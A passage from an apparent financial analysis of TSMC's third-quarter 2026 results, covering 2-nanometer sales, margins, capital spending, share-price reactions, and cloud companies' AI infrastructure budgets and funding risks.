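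Net income was NT$763.06 billion, 2.2% above the LSEG consensus. It rose only 8.0% from the second quarter, but that quarter included the one-time gain on Vanguard shares. Excluding the gain, earnings per share rose about 18%, from NT$25.01 to NT$29.43, roughly the same rate as revenue.

### The 2-nanometer process caught up

Third-quarter results support the view that the earlier shortfall in 2-nanometer sales came from a delay rather than weak demand. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue as before, 2-nanometer sales were about NT$100 billion, three times the second-quarter figure. Inventory fell from 87 to 82 days of sales as TSMC shipped more wafers.

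In July TSMC expected the new process to take 3 to 4 percentage points off gross margin in the second half of the year. The margin fell by only 1.3 points in the third quarter, and the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast was 0.4 points below the third-quarter figure. The process may well have cost as much as TSMC predicted, since the company was also supporting its margin by cutting costs and moving production between older processes to use its machines better.

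Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said overseas factories would reduce TSMC's 2026 gross margin by close to 2 percentage points, the low end of the earlier forecast. He still expected a reduction of 3 to 4 points in later years, so most of the margin loss from the Arizona factories is yet to come.

### TSMC was spending more slowly than planned

The higher capital budget had been one of the main explanations for the July fall, but TSMC then spent less in the third quarter ($13.8 billion) than in the second ($15.7 billion), bringing its nine-month total to $40.6 billion. To meet the budget it had just reaffirmed, it would have to spend $19.4 billion to $23.4 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 24% more than in the second. If it only matched its second-quarter spending, the year's total would be about $56 billion, the top of the range it gave in January.

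A shortage of machines is a more likely reason for the slow pace than doubts about demand. Huang said that equipment was in short supply, though TSMC had made early arrangements with its suppliers. The technology expert 吳金榮 said in 數位時代's *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？專家解讀魏哲家法說會7大訊號* (2026) that ASML's sales had grown about 55% and that it could not make enough of its most advanced machines. Large bills may also have fallen due in the fourth quarter.

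Lower capital spending helped free cash flow, which analysts had expected to weaken. TSMC generated about NT$920 billion from operations and spent NT$443 billion on capital investment, leaving NT$477 billion. That was 66% more than in the second quarter, when TSMC paid nearly all of its income tax for the half-year. If the tax had been spread evenly over that half-year, the increase would have been about 25%.

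### What management said about 2027 and later

C.C. Wei said TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 because higher component prices and economic uncertainty were still hurting consumer products. He described demand for leading-edge chips as extremely strong. TSMC said it was too early to give a capital budget for 2027. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

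TSMC's sales would grow 21% in 2027, to $213 billion, even if quarterly sales stayed at the midpoint of the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. Dolphin's low valuation multiple in July depended on sales growth of about 36% in 2027, which would require average quarterly sales about 12% above that midpoint.

Management was no more precise about how long the boom would last. Wei told analysts that growth in AI accelerator sales through 2029 "probably will be higher" than TSMC's January forecast, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). He had said much the same in July, so investors learned little from this answer.

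He was less hopeful about the chip shortage than he had been in January. 第一财经 reported him saying that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was expanding.

TSMC also added a fourth new 3-nanometer factory to its plans. The factory, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, is due to start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC expected to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, compared with an earlier plan to increase it by about 70% a year. It was assessing sites in Texas and discussing a partnership with Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, though Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved.

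Wei said TSMC did not want to leave business to others and would try to win every opportunity it could. This went further than his July remark about competition, and is another reason not to treat TSMC's expansion as a measure of demand alone.

### How the shares reacted in October

The Taipei stock market closed before TSMC's October conference began, as it had in July, so the Taiex's fall of 1,655 points that day could not have been a reaction to the conference. 數位時代 reported the fall alongside TSMC's record profit, which could make investors' response look as bad as in July.

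Chip stocks were already falling. The Taiex had closed at a record just below 50,000 points on 6 October (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close at record high but fall short of 50,000 points*, 2026), but on 14 October TSMC's ADR lost 3.4% and the Philadelphia index more than 4% (三立新聞網, *美股收盤／通膨升息疑慮「美股收黑」 AMD重挫5.73%、台積電ADR跌3.4%*). US inflation had been higher than expected, and investors were selling CoreWeave's bonds. The company's shares fell more than 15%.

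New York's first regular session after the results was the next day. The closing figures for October come from 張 (2026), in *投資人轉向AI以外標的！美股道瓊漲556點、費半連7跌 台積電ADR跌1.8%*. The calculation is the same as for July.

| First New York session after the results | 16 July | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's ADR | −2.3% or −4% | −1.80% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −4.29% | −0.88% |
| Company-specific return | +2.0 or +0.3 points | −0.9 points |

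TSMC's shares at first did one percentage point worse than the sector in October, even though the company left its capital budget unchanged and its sales forecast beat the consensus by about as much as in July. This is weak evidence against the idea that the higher budget hurt the shares in July, because the gap was small and didn't last. On 16 October the ADR fell 2.3% and the index 3.8%. From the close on 14 October to the close on 20 October, the ADR lost 1.1% and the index 3.4%, a company-specific return of +2.3 points.

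The results may have helped the shares at first. Wallstreetcn reported that TSMC was down nearly 3% in overnight trading before the details came out, and only 0.6% afterwards. But in the regular session the ADR was down 5% at one point. 三立新聞網's *快訊／科技股續殺！台積電ADR一度挫5% 道瓊大漲475點* attributed the fall to worries about overinvestment in AI, rising bond yields and a possible glut of memory chips.

The Taiex rose 0.3% on 16 October, its first session after the results, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 0.3%* (2026). It had fallen 6.47% after the July results.

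Investors were again moving money from technology into other stocks. The Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 1.08% on 15 October while chip stocks fell. Interest rates probably mattered more than in July, because producer prices had just risen at their fastest pace in four and a half years and futures prices implied a 67% chance of a US rate increase in December.

TSMC's shares closed at NT$2,405 on 20 October, 1.4% below their 15 July close, while the Taiex was 1.5% above its close that day. The TSMC figure is inferred from the next morning's opening price in 三立新聞網's *開盤／美伊和談油價降溫！台股大漲逾700點 台積電漲25元*. The ADR was at about $425, almost the same as just after the July results. The Philadelphia index closed at 11,283.81, according to 張's *財報利多抵銷AI投資疑慮！美股漲跌互見道瓊漲529點 台積電ADR漲1.16％* (2026).

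TSMC's profits had grown by October, so investors were paying less for each dollar of profit. The mid-July price was about 24 times annualized second-quarter earnings, excluding the Vanguard gain. The October price was about 20 times third-quarter earnings on the same basis. Either three months of better-than-forecast results had not made investors more confident about the years ahead, or any added confidence had at best offset the effect of higher interest rates.

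### Spending by the cloud companies and Nvidia's sales

The cloud companies did not cut their budgets. The October figures below come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The earlier figures are the parts of the $725 billion total that journalists quoted in July.

| Planned capital spending in 2026 | Figure quoted in July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | About $220 billion |
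| Alphabet | $190 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | $725 billion | $740 billion |

The total rose by only 2%, and the $828 billion in Fortune's headline presumably includes other companies. Microsoft's figure was lower, but the two figures may cover different periods because the company's financial year ends in June. A reduction in Microsoft's orders would be a warning sign.

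By late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That is about four times the 2026 budgets in the table, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the commitments include energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

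Nvidia's sales were stronger evidence that the money was reaching chip companies. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of that, or $108 billion, came from data centers. Nvidia's revenue was growing much faster than TSMC's, partly because TSMC also makes phone and car chips, for which demand was weaker.

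### Doubts that the later results answered

In July some investors feared that cloud companies would soon cut their orders, but this had not happened by November. TSMC's high-performance computing sales rose 22% from the second quarter to the third and accounted for about four-fifths of the company's sales growth.

Cheaper AI models had not reduced chip orders either. Wei said open models were spreading and would increase demand, because they made AI more efficient and easier to adopt. Autumn orders were consistent with his prediction, though more capable models may also have increased the use of AI.

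TSMC's margins also stayed within or above its forecast ranges, and its free cash flow rose. This counters the fear that new factories would immediately hurt shareholders, though TSMC has yet to begin depreciating most of them.

### Why the worry about funding grew

There was more reason to doubt the cloud companies' finances in October than in July. The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. On Epoch AI's trend, Meta would not have reached that point until the third quarter of 2027, about a year later than it did.

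Cloud companies' fixed commitments help TSMC in the short run, because a company that has signed a contract for a data center will probably buy chips to fill it. But these commitments also make disappointing AI revenue more serious for TSMC. Cloud companies would still have to pay for the buildings and power, and chips they haven't ordered yet are among the easier things to cut.

Investors were less forgiving of smaller companies. CoreWeave's shares fell on 14 October, when investors sold its bonds, and recovered only part of the loss the next day. On 20 October Elice, a South Korean supplier of data-center infrastructure, fell 32% on its first day of trading, although investors had reportedly applied for 400 times as many shares as were on offer.

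吳金榮 said that Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan and Broadcom's Hock Tan had both suggested at a forum held by the bank DBS that money for AI might run short, which could reduce demand. Hock Tan's warning is especially notable because Broadcom designs AI chips and benefits when customers expect the boom to continue.

### What strong orders can't show

Nvidia's revenue, TSMC's revenue and the cloud companies' budgets partly count the same spending, so they are not independent signs of demand. When Microsoft buys an Nvidia processor, the price appears in Microsoft's capital spending and Nvidia's revenue, and part of it appears in TSMC's revenue. All three figures rise whether or not Microsoft earns the money back.

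The companies buying AI equipment must earn more and more to cover their spending. The four largest cloud companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $740 billion in 2026, or $1.15 trillion over two years. If 60% of that goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings and power systems that last 20, it adds about $160 billion a year in costs, compared with about $100 billion for the 2026 spending alone. AI revenue therefore has to grow much faster than it would need to for one year's budget.

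Investors also can't detect double ordering from TSMC's sales while chips are scarce, because the company sells everything it makes whether or not customers order more than they need. Customers were still raising their requests in October, either because they needed more chips or because they were competing harder for scarce ones. The reason should become clear once supply catches up, probably not before 2028.

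Investors learned only a little more about unused chips. In July Wei had said that TSMC was checking data centers, and in October he said it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States. He reported good results and said the cloud companies were well prepared, but again gave no figures for sites or delays. Inspections can confirm that a building has electricity, but investors will need several more years of the cloud companies' AI revenue and profits to learn whether customers are paying enough to use the chips.
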